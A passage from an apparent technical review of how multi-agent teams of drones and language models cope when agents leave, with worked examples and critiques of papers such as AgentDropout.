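- After a departure, the remaining agents behave as they did on average before it, with the average taken over what the missing agents would usually have been doing.

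Fiscko and colleagues then replace the $2^N$ teams with a single problem. It keeps every agent, state and transition of the full team and changes only the reward:

$$r^R(x,\alpha)=\sum_n \beta_n\,r_n(x_n,\alpha_n).$$

An agent that will probably leave therefore counts for less. To evaluate a new policy without running it, the planner weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the same signals than the policy that produced them. These weights can become extreme in long episodes. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to choose the recorded signal at each of 50 steps, the episode gets a weight of about 9,100.

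The invented example below has two drones. Drone A earns 6 per step if it surveys its own field and 2 if it relays signals for drone B. Drone B earns 10 per step with a relay and 3 without one. A stays in the team with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.4.

| Drones remaining | Probability | Reward if A relays | Reward if A surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36% | 12 | 9 |
| A only | 54% | 2 | 6 |
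| B only | 4% | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Relaying is best for the full team, but surveying is best on average after departures, because B will probably not be there to benefit from the relay. The weighted reward gives the same averages directly: $0.9\times2+0.4\times10=5.8$ for relaying and $0.9\times6+0.4\times3=6.6$ for surveying.

The row for B alone shows the weakness of the third assumption. B still earns 10 from a relay that has left, because the model has B behave as if A were still doing its usual job. With a more realistic reward of 3, the average for relaying falls to 5.5. When both drones stay with probability 0.5, the assumptions give 6 for relaying and 4.5 for surveying, but the realistic reward lowers relaying to 4.25 and makes surveying the better choice. The equal probabilities multiply every reward by the same number, so they cannot change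 which policy is best.

Training under random masks would remove A in a simulator and record what B earns alone. This requires no assumption about how the remaining agents behave, but it does require a simulator that can model departures or a real team whose members the operator is willing to disable. The method of Fiscko and colleagues needs neither, but the accuracy of its answer depends on its assumptions.

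In one simulation, a team of four lost two agents. The full team's best policy then earned 22% of the value it had earned before, and a robust policy earned 37%. A policy designed for the two remaining agents earned 42%, so 58 percentage points of the drop were unavoidable, and the robust policy recovered 15 of the other 20. Before the agents left, using the robust policy had lowered the team's value by only about 5%. Across 1,000 random five-agent systems, the robust policy was better on average when one or two agents left, but not when more did.

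In the four-agent test, every agent had the same probability of staying, so the weighted reward should have led to the full team's best policy. The robust policy may instead come from another formula in the paper, which averages the best policies for all the possible teams. The two drones are a counterexample to the paper's claim that this average policy achieves the average of the best values for each team. The best choice for each possible team gives an average of 8.0 in the table, but no policy can average more than 6.6 unless A knows whether B is still there.

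### Running with fewer agents and performing well

Attention lets a network run with any number of teammates, just as it does with any number of cameras. *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents* (Tang, Xu and Wang, 2022) uses attention so that agents can join or leave during training. The network ignores agents that have left.

Their only test of an agent leaving used two red and two green agents, each of which had to reach a home of its own colour without colliding with the others. When one red agent left, the other three earned high rewards immediately, while a new team trained from scratch took 70,000 episodes to catch up. The test shows that the network can keep its skills with fewer agents. It does not show that the remaining agents can take over a lost teammate's job, because each only had to reach its own home.

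In Lamenza and colleagues' experiments, drones had to take over unfinished work. They trained in teams of one to eight, with up to 36 sensors. The shared policy and its critic used attention and masked out missing drones and any sensors whose data had already been collected. Every active drone adds its own experience, so drawing all team sizes equally often would give single drones under 3% of the training data and teams of eight 22%. Making each size's probability proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of drones, evens out these shares if episodes are equally long. This weighting raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for single drones.

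A policy trained on varied team sizes, but without any drones failing during missions, succeeded 99.6% of the time in tests without failures and 99.7% of the time at the highest failure rate in the main test. Adding failures to training brought no consistent benefit. After a drone fails, the survivors form a smaller team, which the policy has already learned to control.

The same architecture trained only with five drones could still run with fewer, but its success rate fell sharply as failures became more frequent. The policy trained on varied team sizes kept a high success rate even when all but one drone failed at the start. An ordinary network without attention, which received $-1$ in place of missing readings, also reached a success rate near 100% when trained on varied sizes, though it learned more slowly and took 7.2 seconds longer per mission on average. The paper reports no tests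 of that network with failures during missions.

A high success rate also doesn't reflect large differences in speed, because the time limit was a generous 500 seconds. In a separate test without failures, missions took an average of 119 seconds with one drone, 149 with two and 25 with eight, counting failed missions as 500 seconds. Two drones were slower than one, so the policy had evidently not learned to coordinate a pair well. Each condition used only one training run, and all the drones knew immediately when a teammate had failed.

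*DRAMA* (2025), a system for coordinating agents, also depends on reassigning work. When the team shrank from five agents to three, it still completed the task, while all the comparison systems failed because they could not hand unfinished jobs to the remaining agents.

### Teams of language models

Developers also build teams from language models, giving each agent a role and letting the agents pass text to one another. In *AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agents answer a question over several rounds. Each link between two agents has a weight, the probability of using that link, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the team's score. The method then removes the agents with the weakest links from each round, trains the weights again and removes the weakest remaining links. "Dropout" here means removing selected agents and links, not training under random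 masks. The language models do not change, so they cannot learn to cope with a missing teammate.

Removing agents and links is meant to reduce token use and improve answers. Wang and colleagues report 21.6% fewer input tokens, 18.4% fewer output tokens and a 1.14-point gain in performance compared with earlier methods. With a small model, the full team averaged 65.7% on six benchmarks, and the reduced team averaged 68.7%. Choosing the agents to remove at random, while still learning which links to remove, gave 66.7%. Wang and colleagues also claim "structure robustness", meaning that the method works with different initial patterns of links, not that the team can survive losing an agent.

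Even at a drop rate of 0.8 for agents and links, the average score was 66.0%, slightly above the full team's. A single model answering directly scored 64.2%, so the team added little on these tasks and dropping parts of it could do little harm. The choice of agents to remove may also depend on the subject. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) increased AgentDropout's training set from 60 to 200 examples from a single subject. Average accuracy on other subjects rose by about 1 point for two of the six training sets and fell by 0.5 to 4.3 points for the other four.

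*PublicAgent* (2025) measured more directly how much a team relies on each agent, by removing agents one at a time from a team that analyses public data. Without the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the team often produced nothing useful, with 243 to 280 complete failures. Without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, the team still produced answers, but they were worse. One would expect this pattern from specialised agents that cannot replace one another.

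An agent can also keep answering while its work gets worse. *MeshHeal* (2026) studies such failures in networks of language models. It points out that sending later tasks to other agents does not repair the current task, and that once the team avoids an agent, it gets no new evidence that the agent has recovered. The team could get that evidence by occasionally giving the agent a test question that does not affect the result.

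Spare agents help only if they fail at different times. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the team takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one language model may well share many mistakes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that evaluations almost always report average accuracy, and proposes combining estimates of each agent's failure rate with a model of how failures spread through the team. That would let a developer check whether an extra agent makes the team more reliable.

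### Dependence on a strong teammate

None of these experiments tested whether dropout during training makes a team less dependent on its strongest member. Kim and colleagues broke links without regard to which agent was most useful, and Lamenza and colleagues used identical drones. AgentDropout removes the agents that seem to contribute least, which would leave a team's dependence on its best agent unchanged or increase it.

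Random agent dropout should help because it gives weaker agents more useful feedback. Suppose a strong agent completes a shared task by itself in 90% of episodes. A weaker teammate then affects the result in at most 10% of episodes and learns little from the rest. If training removes the strong agent in 20% of episodes, the weaker one can affect the result in up to 28%. It also practises the whole task instead of only the part that the strong agent leaves.

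To test this, researchers could train teams of unequal agents with and without agent dropout, then remove the strongest agent from each. As with a lost sensor or motor, a team trained from the start without that agent would show how much of the drop in performance is unavoidable. Researchers could also block the strongest agent's messages while it keeps acting, because a team may depend more on the information that agent shares than on its actions.
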